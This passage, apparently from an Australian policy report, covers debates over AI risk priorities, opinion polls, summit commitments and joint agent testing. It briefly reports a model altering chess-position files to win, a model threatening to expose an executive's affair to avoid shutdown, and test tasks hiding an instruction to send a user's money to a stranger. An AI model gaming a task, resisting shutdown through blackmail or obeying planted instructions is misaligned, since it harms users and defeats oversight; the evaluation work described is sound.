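There is little sign of such displacement in Australian policy. Fraser recounts that a royal commission recommended reform of automated government decisions in July 2023, and that the Attorney-General committed in 2024 to consult on a second round of privacy reform. Both reforms were running late well before ministers announced the Institute in November 2025. The Institute's budget is only about A$30 million over four years, and its head, Kate Conroy, plans to work on immediate harms to vulnerable people as well as on frontier risks, according to Weatherall. Industry and the Productivity Commission opposed the mandatory guardrails, which would have required basic fairness from high-risk AI. Good Ancestors supported the guardrails' broad direction.

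The Institute may have made the guardrails easier to drop, in which case some of the loss would have fallen on the campaigns on present harms. This narrower worry is harder to dismiss, because ministers announced the Institute one week before they shelved the guardrails, and a testing body is cheaper and less contentious than binding rules. The timing fits, but no public evidence shows that ministers traded one for the other.

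The argument about company interests goes back to May 2023, when AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, then a philosopher at the Australian National University, Howard and Narayanan replied that the industry leaders who signed were the people best placed to use AI to gain wealth and power, and that the rules they proposed would entrench them. Digital Rights Watch, by contrast, suspects that hype about AI, whether fearful or enthusiastic, helps companies that want few rules. Some of the statement's organisers answered in TIME that most signatories were academics with no job in industry. A danger may be real whatever a company's motives, but those motives are a good reason to be wary of rules the company has drafted.

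Lazar and colleagues also asked why anyone should trust governments to manage future AI if they will not do the hard work on today's systems. This argument is stronger for institutions than for particular laws. A regulator that has spent years investigating chatbots will be more useful in an emergency than one set up after it begins. But privacy reform would not stop a model from explaining how to make a virus, and checks on DNA orders would not help a job applicant rejected by biased software.

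### The case that catastrophe gets too little attention

In July 2023, Australians for AI Safety made the opposite complaint. In *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI* (2023), it accused Ed Husic, then the industry minister, of dismissing catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a forum on AI in Melbourne, was disappointed that the government's 42-page discussion paper did not mention such harm.

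People who make this complaint argue that ministers tend to neglect future disasters because they have no victims yet to speak up, whereas a scam victim can complain to a regulator, a journalist or a member of parliament. They also argue that the possible damage is so large that even a small chance of it justifies precautions, and that a government that waits for proof may act too late.

Catastrophic risk was plainly neglected in 2023, but less so since. The Senate committee gave it its own heading in 2024, and by July 2026 the Institute was testing frontier models. But the government's safety priorities that month still mainly concerned familiar harms, so the political pressure that Sadler's campaign complained about has not disappeared.

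Niusha Shafiabady, one of the two researchers who answered yes in 2025, cited surveys of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of an extinction-level outcome this century was about 5%. That estimate is an opinion about an unprecedented event, but even a risk one-tenth as large would outrank many dangers that governments prepare for. The surveys cannot measure how much any Australian policy would reduce the risk, which a minister needs to know before choosing that policy over, say, more staff for the privacy regulator. Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra, was unsure whether AI was an existential risk and wanted "common-sense mitigations just in case". Her reasoning supports cheap measures, such as transparency rules, better than it supports expensive ones.

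In a July 2026 speech in Sydney, Charlton argued against waiting to act. Charlton said in *AI Safety Forum* that a model losing to a strong chess program altered the files recording the positions of the pieces. In a simulated company, another model threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down, in 96% of trials. Charlton said that nobody had seen such blackmail outside a test, and that the time to act was while this kind of behaviour remained in the laboratory. But the Medicare breach had happened a month before the speech, and OpenAI did not disclose it until September. The delay strongly supports monitoring and compulsory incident reporting.

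As a general rule, though, "act before the evidence is in" could justify action against any imagined danger. Testing partly solves this problem because it costs little and produces the missing evidence.

Neither side has asked the government to ignore the other's concerns. Lazar and colleagues accepted that extreme risks "should be part of that conversation, but they should not dominate it". Two months later Sadler said his campaign wanted AI safety to be considered alongside other issues. The press release quoting him also mentioned "mounting examples of real-world harms".

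### Shared demands and real differences

The overlap is clearest in what the groups ask the government to do.

| Measure | Groups focused on present harms | Good Ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific law | Human Rights Commission and Electronic Frontiers Australia | Yes, centred on transparency and accountability |
| Incident reporting | Electronic Frontiers Australia, under a regulator that can require it | Yes, starting with a small voluntary scheme |
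| AI Safety Institute | SafeAI and Weatherall want more resources for it | Recommended its creation |
| Model testing | Electronic Frontiers Australia wants it before release; SafeAI wants a national testing capacity | Wants developers to publish a scorecard for each model |
| Critical infrastructure law for AI data centres | Electronic Frontiers Australia | Yes |
| Federal Human Rights Act | Human Rights Commission and Electronic Frontiers Australia | Not among its 2025 recommendations |
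| Privacy reform | Electronic Frontiers Australia and SafeAI | Not among its 2025 recommendations |
| Screening of DNA orders | Not among the demands described above | Yes |

Electronic Frontiers Australia has changed its position the most. In 2023 it doubted that AI needed its own legislation, but it now wants an AI Safety, Accountability and Transparency Act and an independent regulator called the Australian AI Safety Commission. Good Ancestors has accepted part of the case for relying on existing law. Its 2025 survey led Australians for AI Safety to recommend strengthening existing regulation where possible and adding new measures for the novel risks of general-purpose AI.

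Both sides support testing, but they would test for different things. An auditor checking whether a recruitment tool discriminates needs data on real applicants and the employer's decisions. Testing whether a frontier model can help someone make a weapon requires specialists with access to the model, ideally before its release. An institute with a small staff would have to choose how much of each kind of testing to do.

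A Human Rights Act would address only some of the catastrophic-risk camp's concerns. The version Electronic Frontiers Australia proposes would let individuals and representative groups bring claims, and would require federal agencies to respect rights when they buy, design or use AI. It would have helped people pursued under Robodebt, but it would place no direct duty on a company training a model in California.

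The sharpest disagreement is over data centres, and it does not follow the division between present and future harm. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, wants to pause approvals for very large centres because of their water and energy use, and to give some local councils a veto. Good Ancestors and the roundtable of SafeAI, which campaigns on present harms, both favour more computing infrastructure in Australia. The roundtable does so partly because local ownership would give the country more control over how companies operate.

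### The government's July 2026 safety priorities

A week after the Prime Minister's July speech, six ministers issued a joint list of safety priorities. Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* assigns each of the five to a minister:

- Digital duty of care: the communications minister, Anika Wells, will seek a law requiring AI companies to design for safety and address potential harms in advance.
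- Privacy: the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, will consult on the second round of reform.
- Work: the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, will pursue AI safety through a forum of government, employers and unions.
- Consumer law: the assistant minister Andrew Leigh will examine risks such as surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses personal data to set prices, and purchases made by AI agents.
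- Automated decisions: Rowland will develop a framework for their use in federal agencies.

These five measures are close to what the campaigns on present harms had requested. Fraser, a legal researcher at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that they are mostly old promises. The government had committed to the duty of care in late 2024, and the Treasury had concluded only nine months earlier that consumer law was basically adequate for AI. Fraser argued that the measures fit poorly under the heading of AI safety, and that nobody had explained how they fitted together or who would coordinate them. Fraser wants a better-funded and more independent Institute with stronger powers to hold AI companies to account.

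The criticism of leadership is fair, since four ministers share the five tasks. The choice of topics is easier to defend, because the list covers everyday harms and Charlton had treated frontier risks in the Sydney speech as mainly the Institute's subject. But new laws will achieve little if agencies do not follow them. MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026) reported that only four of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making had made the disclosure that existing law requires.

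Fraser thought the duty of care was the most promising of the five because it could apply to many kinds of foreseeable harm. How much catastrophic risk it would cover depends on its wording. A duty owed only to a service's users would protect a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm, but not the victims of a cyberattack that someone planned with the same chatbot.

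## What Australians think of AI risk and regulation

Both camps in the dispute over priorities claim public support, and both can cite opinion polls. But pollsters have measured four different attitudes: worry about AI, belief that it could cause a catastrophe, support for regulation, and the priority people give AI relative to other problems. Someone who has lost money to a deepfake scam might worry a lot about AI and want tougher rules for online platforms, yet find talk of extinction absurd and vote based on housing prices.

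### Worry about AI

Only about a third of Australians say AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, has asked the same question about this twice. In March 2026, 64% agreed that "the potential risks of AI outweigh the potential benefits to society" and 34% took the opposite view (Lyons-Jones, *Poll 2026*, 2026). Two years earlier, the split was 52% to 45%. Lowy drew both samples, of about 2,000 people each, from the same panel (Lowy Institute, *2024 Report*, 2024). Sampling error could explain about three points of the 12-point rise in agreement, so most of the change is real.

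The research company Roy Morgan found a similar trend with a different question in *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025). In October 2025, 65% of respondents thought AI creates more problems than it solves, up from 57% in 2023. Half the respondents saw the statement in reverse, which guards against people's tendency to agree with a pollster's statements. The figure was 61% when the question was about AI's effect on them personally.

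In the SafeAI campaign's own poll, Minderoo Foundation's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), 46% of respondents said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, 33% said the reverse and 21% were unsure. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an international study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, reported only the share who believed the benefits outweigh the risks. That share was 30% in Australia, the lowest in any country surveyed. In the same study, 62% of Australians were worried about AI and 45% were optimistic, so at least 7% were both.

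*No worries?* (Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey in which the National Security College at the Australian National University (ANU) asked how serious 15 threats would be to Australia over the next ten years. AI-enabled attacks ranked first, with 77% of respondents rating them a moderate or major threat. The item read "Use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people or businesses", so it covered attacks by people using AI. People in the college's focus groups talked about cloned voices, fake celebrity endorsements and phishing emails, and one woman's husband had lost about A$60,000 to an investment scam. News coverage blurred the distinction between people attacking with AI and AI itself being a threat, as in Startup Daily's *Around 3 in every four Australians see AI has a threat* (2025). Good Ancestors could fairly cite the 77% as evidence of concern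 about misuse, but not about loss of control.

### Belief in catastrophe

Many more Australians worry about AI than expect it to cause a disaster. Roy Morgan asked whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", and 25% said yes, up from 20% in 2023. Respondents could answer only yes or no, and someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly choose either. The result therefore shows how many people take the idea seriously, but not how likely they think extinction is.

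In the University of Queensland's Survey Assessing Risks from AI, conducted in early 2024, about a third of the 1,141 respondents thought it at least "moderately likely" that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Respondents ranked AI as the third most likely cause of extinction, after nuclear war and climate change. People have more reason to say yes when asked about 50 years than about Roy Morgan's 20, and respondents may attach very different probabilities to "moderately likely".

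In a much-quoted finding from the same survey, Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024) reported in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* that 80% of respondents thought preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The wording closely follows the one-sentence statement on extinction that AI executives and researchers signed in 2023. People can agree with it without believing catastrophe is likely, just as they can want governments to prevent a nuclear war they do not expect. The paper's title also omits the word "catastrophic", which makes the finding sound as if it covers every kind of AI risk.

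Prompting strongly affects these answers. When SafeAI's pollsters listed 17 possible problems, 68% of respondents were moderately or very concerned about AI becoming conscious and escaping human control, though that ranked only 16th. When they asked people to name AI's biggest risk in their own words, only 10% mentioned loss of control or something similar. Job losses came first at 22%, followed by misinformation and privacy at 15% each and crime at 11%.

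Respondents to the ANU survey rated the likelihood and consequences of threats separately, and their answers show how a threat can worry people without seeming catastrophic. Of those who rated AI-enabled attacks, 89% thought them more likely than not within five years, but only 13% expected the consequences to be catastrophic and another 48% expected them to be "major". By comparison, 36% thought a foreign military attack would be catastrophic, though most considered one unlikely.

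### Is AI 4,000 times less safe than flying?

When the University of Queensland repeated its survey in 2025, 94% of the 933 respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares that expectation with forecasts of an AI catastrophe and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, equivalent to five Dreamliner aircraft crashing every day.

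The public supplied only the safety standard. The multiple depends on forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, whose estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 ran from 2% to 12%. Working backwards from the claim shows what else it assumes:

- Airline accidents kill about 150 people a year, and 4,000 times 150 is 600,000.
- Five crashes a day make 1,825 a year. With about 330 people on each aircraft, that is also about 600,000 deaths.
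- Over the 75 years to 2100, 600,000 deaths a year add up to 45 million. These are expected deaths, meaning the number who would die multiplied by the chance of its happening.
- A 2% chance of catastrophe produces 45 million expected deaths only if the average catastrophe kills 2.25 billion people.

The death toll therefore matters as much as the probability, but Noetel's article includes no estimate of it. If every catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, a 2% chance would mean about 213,000 expected deaths a year, and AI would be about 1,400 times worse than aviation. For AI to be 4,000 times worse, roughly one catastrophe in five would have to kill everyone.

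The comparison also depends on the unit of risk. Aviation's record of one death per 30 million passenger flights measures risk per use, while the 4,000-fold claim compares deaths per year. If people used AI a billion times a day and 600,000 deaths were expected each year, the risk per use would be about one in 600,000, or only 50 times the risk of a flight. Neither unit is obviously right. Risk per flight makes sense because passengers choose to fly and bear most of the danger, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI.

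The two risks also rest on different evidence, because investigators count aviation deaths after they happen, while nobody can check a forecast of an unprecedented event against past cases. The image of daily crashes is also misleading because it averages the risk into a steady loss of life. The 2% estimate implies a 98% chance of no catastrophe by 2100 and a small chance that hundreds of millions or billions of people die. The average may also understate the danger for anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many generations.

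The exact multiple is therefore unreliable, but even if the forecasters' lowest estimate were a hundred times too high, the same calculation would still give AI 40 times as many expected deaths per year as aviation. A sceptic has to reject the forecasts almost entirely or argue that this is the wrong measure. It is also unclear what the 94% had in mind. Some may have been thinking of products such as chatbots and self-driving cars, for which aviation-style testing and accident investigation are a more natural comparison than the odds of human extinction.

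### Support for regulation

Large majorities of Australians want AI regulated. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, 77% said regulation was necessary. The University of Queensland reported that in 2024, 86% wanted a new government body for AI, similar to the medicines regulator, and two-thirds would have supported a six-month pause in AI development.

These majorities do not show which kind of regulation the public prefers. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80% expected oversight by the government and existing regulators, 76% expected international rules and 77% expected regulation shared with industry. Respondents evidently agreed with most of the options they were offered. Many Australians must hold both views, since 86% wanted a new body in one survey and 80% wanted existing regulators involved in another, so neither number settles whether Australia needs an AI-specific regulator.

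Answers about particular uses of AI are more informative. In March 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, surveyed 1,504 people for its *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey* (2026). Ninety-six percent wanted conditions on AI decisions that might affect them, and 81% wanted a right to have a human review the decision. While 64% accepted AI for detecting fraud, only 25% accepted it for deciding who gets a loan or a benefit. These results support measures that groups working on present harms want, such as privacy reform and limits on automated decisions.

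Support for strict rules depends heavily on whether there is a middle option. SafeAI's pollsters offered three:

- 36% chose "strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation".
- 53% chose a balanced approach, with "clear rules to protect people, but still allow innovation".
- 5% chose minimal rules that "let the market decide and only regulate if issues arise".

The balanced option is hard to turn down because it promises both safety and innovation. Support for strict rules was 36% at first, but it rose to 69%, against 22% for minimal rules, when the pollsters asked those who chose the balanced option which way they leaned. Either 36% or 69% could truthfully be reported as support for strict rules. Both figures have grown since August 2025, when they were 28% and 64%. Hardly anyone wants to leave AI to the market.

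When the Queensland researchers asked people to choose in 2025, 72% thought the government should put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Too little regulation worried 74% more than too much, while 26% said the opposite. 80% favoured a ten-year delay to advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. That answer shows how people value safety when the result is guaranteed, but no government could promise that a delay would reduce the risk tenfold or that other countries would join it.

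### Why similar questions give different numbers

The surveys differ in how they found people and who paid for them.

| Survey | Dates | Sample and method | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons-Jones | 2–15 March 2026 | 2,013 adults, randomly recruited panel | Lowy Institute |
| Medcalf and colleagues | November 2024, July 2025, February 2026 | 6,013, 6,049 and 8,162 adults, same panel | ANU National Security College |
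| OAIC | 16–30 March 2026 | 1,504 adults, same panel | Privacy regulator |
| Minderoo Foundation | 20–28 January 2026 | 2,010 adults, online with quotas | SafeAI campaign |
| Roy Morgan | 2–4 October 2025 | 3,543 adults, text message | Roy Morgan |
| Noetel and colleagues | 18 January–5 February 2024 | 1,141 adults, online panel with quotas | University of Queensland, with a grant from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund |
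| Noetel | 2025 | 933 Australians | University of Queensland |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Published 2025 | Australian part of an international survey | University of Melbourne and KPMG |

Most of the gap between Lowy's 64% and SafeAI's 46%, in polls only about six weeks apart, comes from undecided respondents. In SafeAI's poll 21% were unsure, whereas only about 2% of Lowy's respondents gave no opinion. If SafeAI's undecided respondents had split the same way as the other respondents, 58% would have said the risks outweigh the benefits, and the gap would have shrunk from 18 points to about six.

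The share of Australians who gave the optimistic answer hardly varies between polls, at 30% in the Melbourne–KPMG study, 33% in SafeAI's poll, 34% in Lowy's and 35% in Roy Morgan's. The pessimistic share ranges from 46% to 65% because many people have mixed or weak views, and some pollsters push them to choose. Polls without an "unsure" option overstate how many Australians have made up their minds against AI.

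Question wording can affect how positive people appear about AI, even within one poll. Among SafeAI's respondents, 48% said AI was positive for society overall, while 33% said its benefits outweigh its risks. Asking about risk prompts people to imagine what could go wrong, whereas they may think of what a technology does for them now when asked whether it is positive.

Sampling probably explains some of the remaining difference. Lowy, the ANU college and the privacy regulator all used Life in Australia, a panel whose members are recruited at random by telephone or post. A quota sample matches the population on age, gender and region, but can still include too many people who are comfortable with technology. That would affect the result, because only 34% of the AI users in SafeAI's poll said the risks outweigh the benefits, which implies about 62% among everyone else. Random recruitment can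 also skew a sample, because few people agree to join the panel. Lowy's cumulative response rate was 2.6%. Weighting corrects for known differences such as age and education, but not for an unusual interest in public affairs.

The privacy regulator found that trust in social media companies fell from 14% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. Some of the fall may be due to a different sample, because the regulator moved from an ordinary online panel to Life in Australia over the same period (OAIC, 2026). Its finding that only 4% trust AI companies is safer to use as a snapshot than as part of a trend.

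SafeAI campaigns for AI rules, yet its poll has the lowest share of people who think the risks outweigh the benefits, so sponsorship does not explain the pattern. A sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions. The Queensland researchers, who want stronger regulation, asked about catastrophe and delay, and a privacy regulator asked about personal data.

### Is the support broad but shallow?

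Sceptics can accept these numbers but doubt that concern about AI affects how people vote. Most people will agree that the government should do more about a problem when a pollster raises it, but few may think about AI when they vote.

The evidence on public awareness supports the sceptics. SafeAI's poll took place about two months after ministers announced the Institute and seven weeks after they released the National AI Plan, but only 9% of respondents had heard of either. Just 4% recalled any recent government announcement about AI, and more than a third of those could not say what it was. In the Melbourne–KPMG study, 90% were unaware of any Australian law or policy on AI and only 30% thought current safeguards were adequate, so many people must have judged the safeguards inadequate without knowing what they were. Australians also had less interest in learning more about AI than any other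 nationality in the study.

AI does not rank high among people's concerns. When SafeAI asked people how important ten issues were to them personally, AI came eighth, with 68% calling it moderately or very important. Digital privacy came first with 87%, and the future of employment came second with 83%. Most of the other issues concerned technology or the online world, and the list did not include housing or health care, so the poll could not show how AI compares with them. Economic hardship was the dominant subject in the ANU college's focus groups, even though they were meant to be about national security. *Holding together* (2026) describes a separate ANU poll of 3,662 adults in March 2026 that suggests why. A record 34.9% were finding it difficult to live on their income, according to ANU's *Most Australians believe life was better 50 years ago* (2026).

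There is little direct evidence on whether AI affects how Australians vote. Lowy, SafeAI and Roy Morgan did not ask about it. Information Age's *Aussies more scared than excited about AI* reported that Australians for AI Safety cited the Melbourne–KPMG results just before the 2025 federal election to press the major parties to act. Labor won the election and shelved the mandatory guardrails seven months later, at little electoral risk because so few voters noticed.

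People with low awareness of regulation can still care about it, just as they can care whether their medicines are safe without knowing which agency tests them. The preference for more regulation has also appeared in surveys with different sponsors, samples and wording, which would be unlikely if people were answering at random. It is less clear how much they would pay for it. Lowy's question on climate change mentions "significant costs", and only 49% support action on those terms. The main AI polls mention slower innovation or delayed technology, but not higher prices or taxes, so they probably make support look firmer than it is.

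Public opinion currently allows ministers to regulate AI more than it pressures them to. Concern about job losses could increase that pressure, because it connects AI to the economic worries that already influence votes. In the March 2026 ANU poll, 30.3% of employed people were concerned that machines or computer programs would replace them, nearly double the share in 2018.

A shock could also change opinion quickly. The share of Australians who rated terrorism a serious threat rose from 59% in July 2025 to 72% in February 2026, two months after the attack at Bondi, the deadliest in the country's history. All these AI surveys predate OpenAI's disclosure of the Medicare breach in September 2026, so they cannot show whether it had a similar effect.

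## Using international summit commitments to press the government

Few voters pay attention to AI policy, so advocates needed another way to press ministers. From 2024 they argued that Australia had committed at a summit in Seoul to create an AI safety institute and had not done so. The wording Australia signed is weaker than that, although ministers later also described it as a commitment to create an institute.

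### What Australia signed

Governments and companies can record what they have agreed in several forms, which differ in legal force:

- A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once it enters into force.
- A declaration records views and aims that governments share. It is a political document that no court can enforce.
- A statement of intent lists what governments hope to do together, also without legal force.
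- A company's voluntary commitment binds no government. AI developers made their own Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, which the leaders' declaration merely "notes".

In November 2023 Australia joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain. It signed no treaty there or at the second summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Four months earlier, campaigners had accused Ed Husic of dismissing that danger. The signatories resolved to support an international network of scientific research and put "relevant public sector capability" on their shared agenda, but the declaration does not mention safety institutes.

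A smaller group of governments, including Australia's, also met AI companies at Bletchley to discuss testing. According to the British chair's summary, *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023), governments planned to invest in their own capacity to test models, "depending on their circumstances". This is the closest either summit came to a promise to build a testing body, but the qualification lets each government decide that its circumstances do not allow it.

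At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an attached Statement of Intent. Ministers from a larger group agreed to a Ministerial Statement the next day. The sentence that mattered most to Australian campaigners is in the Declaration's fourth paragraph, where the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by participants to create or expand "AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

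The other two documents add little on this point. In the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders commend the creation of such bodies and express a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. The ministers planned to share testing methods through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". They said more about the risks, naming models that could help people make biological weapons or that could escape human oversight by copying themselves.

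None of these documents obliged Australia to create an institute. They amounted to a political undertaking to cooperate on safety science.

### The argument from commitments

The advocates argued that the government should fund an institute because Australia had promised one and, unlike its peers that made the same promise, had not kept it.

The first step depends on a shortened quotation. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a press release about evidence to the 2024 Senate inquiry, stated that the Seoul participants had committed to "create or expand AI safety institutes". In the Seoul Declaration, those words follow "support", not "commit", and the release omits the alternatives to an institute. Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) similarly told the Treasury that the Declaration "commits us" to create or expand institutes.

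A more accurate version of the claim would still have had some force, because a leader who publicly supports other countries' efforts to build safety institutes can expect questions about what is happening at home. It would have been a charge of inconsistency, though, rather than the broken promise that campaigners alleged.

The second step is also weak. Britain launched its institute at the Bletchley summit, six months before Seoul, so it was not fulfilling a Seoul commitment. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), Greg Sadler called Australia "the only signatory that is yet to meet its obligations". Electronic Frontiers Australia (2025) made much the same claim after that year's federal budget. But Germany and Italy also signed the Seoul Declaration, and neither belongs to the network of safety institutes that grew out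 of it. They could have had institutes outside the network, but the campaign's press releases name institutes only in Britain, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

The third step, that Australia had not followed through, was true of an institute until November 2025, but not of the network, which was the most specific undertaking in the Seoul documents. After the summit, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) announced that Australia would join the network and that the department would coordinate the country's part. Australia was a founding member when the network began in November 2024. The network's mission statement covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), so Australia could take part without having an institute.

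Ministers nevertheless adopted the campaigners' version. Announcing the Institute, Andrew Charlton told reporters that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute at the Seoul AI Summit", and Tim Ayres agreed (Ayres, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, 2025). Their written announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), mentions the network but not a commitment to establish an institute. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) shows that a brief officials cleared the day before refers only to a commitment "to collaborate with international partners on AI safety". The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) likewise described a commitment to join the network.

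Australian representatives may have given an undertaking in Seoul that the summit documents do not record, or ministers may have preferred to present a new spending decision as a promise kept. Either way, their remarks show how the government chose to present the Seoul summit 18 months later, and do not change what it signed there.

The government could have acted on the Seoul wording by funding a research programme at CSIRO, the national science agency, so advocates still had to explain why an institute was better. The pre-budget submission, which proposed A$8–50 million a year, gave five arguments for an institute and listed international commitments last. The others were AI's economic value, a possible export industry in AI assurance (testing and documentation meant to show that a system is safe enough to use), public trust, and the government's need for its own technical staff.

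### What a non-binding promise can achieve

A summit document gives officials a reason to spend time on a subject. Before the Institute existed, the industry department joined the network, attended its meetings and organised Australian contributions to its tests. In July 2025 Australia and Canada led work on a research agenda for managing the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). The November 2025 brief to ministers said that announcing the Institute would reaffirm what Australia had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris.

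Advocates can also use a promise to embarrass a minister, because an unkept promise is easier to explain to a journalist than the technical case for testing models. *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, published in The Strategist in 2025, made the complaint one about foreign policy. It argued that with global norms eroding, Australia should not break commitments to partners such as Britain, South Korea and the European Union. The independent senator David Pocock had already expressed concern that Husic was setting up temporary advisory bodies but no lasting institute.

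The summit documents set no deadline for creating an institute, but a country without one has to explain why at each new international meeting. Ministers announced the Institute nine days before the network met in San Diego in December 2025. The department's brief mentions that meeting as a chance to build awareness of the Institute, but it also links the announcement to National AI Week and to the National AI Plan, due a week later. The meeting may therefore have had little influence on the timing.

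A government can relieve this kind of pressure without doing much. The Seoul wording does not specify a budget or powers, or guarantee independence. A February 2026 brief from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the Institute as a departmental branch with no statutory powers, but creating it was enough for ministers to say they had kept the promise. Advocates who wanted a stronger body had to find other arguments.

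### The international network and its joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at the San Diego meeting, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

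The new name describes the network's work of improving testing methods. The network does not license models or set binding standards. In 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose a benchmark, bring out a model's full abilities and make results comparable (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

The network has published three joint testing exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a second in February 2025 on cyber security and on how models behave in different languages, and a third in July 2025 on AI agents. Singapore led the part of the third exercise that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cyber security. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how the fraud and leakage tests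 worked:

1. The team gathered 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.
2. Two unnamed models attempted the tasks as agents, using simulated tools so that nothing they did could affect the real world.
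3. Two other models judged each agent's reasoning, actions and final answer.
4. People fluent in each language judged the same records, and the team compared their verdicts with those of the models.

The larger agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail without causing harm, either by refusing a harmless request or, on some tasks, by being unable to use the tools. The team ran each combination of model and language only once and treated the results mainly as a trial of the method. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the pass rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

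The comparison of AI judges with human ones is more useful. The AI judges disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. If a small institute uses models to mark its tests, these results are a reason to have people check a good share of the marking.

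Australia helped check the English verdicts and proposed more measures. The technical work came from CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales' AI institute, which contributed to both halves of the exercise.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines which members had real control over the joint tests. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises. Canada and Kenya have no documented role in running models in any of the three, although Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third. By this measure, Australia did more of the hands-on testing than some members that had an institute, although it had none itself.

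This weakens the claim that Australia needed an institute to meet its commitments, but it does not show that the arrangement could last. Adan and colleagues argue that independent evaluators must also be able to repeat tests as new models appear, which is difficult for outside organisations that come together for one exercise. The countries that led the exercises also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results, so Australia gained experience by taking part but had limited control over what the network tested.

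### The International AI Safety Report

Countries at Bletchley also agreed to an annual report on the science of frontier AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. CSIRO's chief scientist, Bronwyn Fox, was to represent Australia on the panel overseeing it, according to Technology Decisions' *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*. Liming Zhu of Data61 was Australia's representative for the second edition, in 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) lists the Gradient Institute, Old Ways New, Harmony Intelligence and Good Ancestors among the contributors from civil society and industry.

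The report reviews evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, so advocates can cite it on the risks but not as an endorsement of an Australian institute. Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence both pressed for an institute and sometimes cite the report, which they helped to write. Australia's AI Safety Institute says more than 100 experts contributed, so neither group could have shaped the findings much.

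### Paris, India and the proposal to host a summit

The later summits moved away from safety, as their names suggest. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley and the Seoul summit were followed by the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. Australia signed the Paris statement. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network planned to meet at the Indian summit to compare lessons and agree on its next priorities. Australia's membership of the network gave it a technical role there.

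Institutions have also removed "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, ten months before the network dropped the word. The Strategist argued that the British change made little difference to priorities, since the institute still studied malicious use and loss of control. The Strategist also recommended "security" for the name of Australia's institute. A change of name matters more for a summit, because the host's choice of theme determines what leaders discuss and sign.

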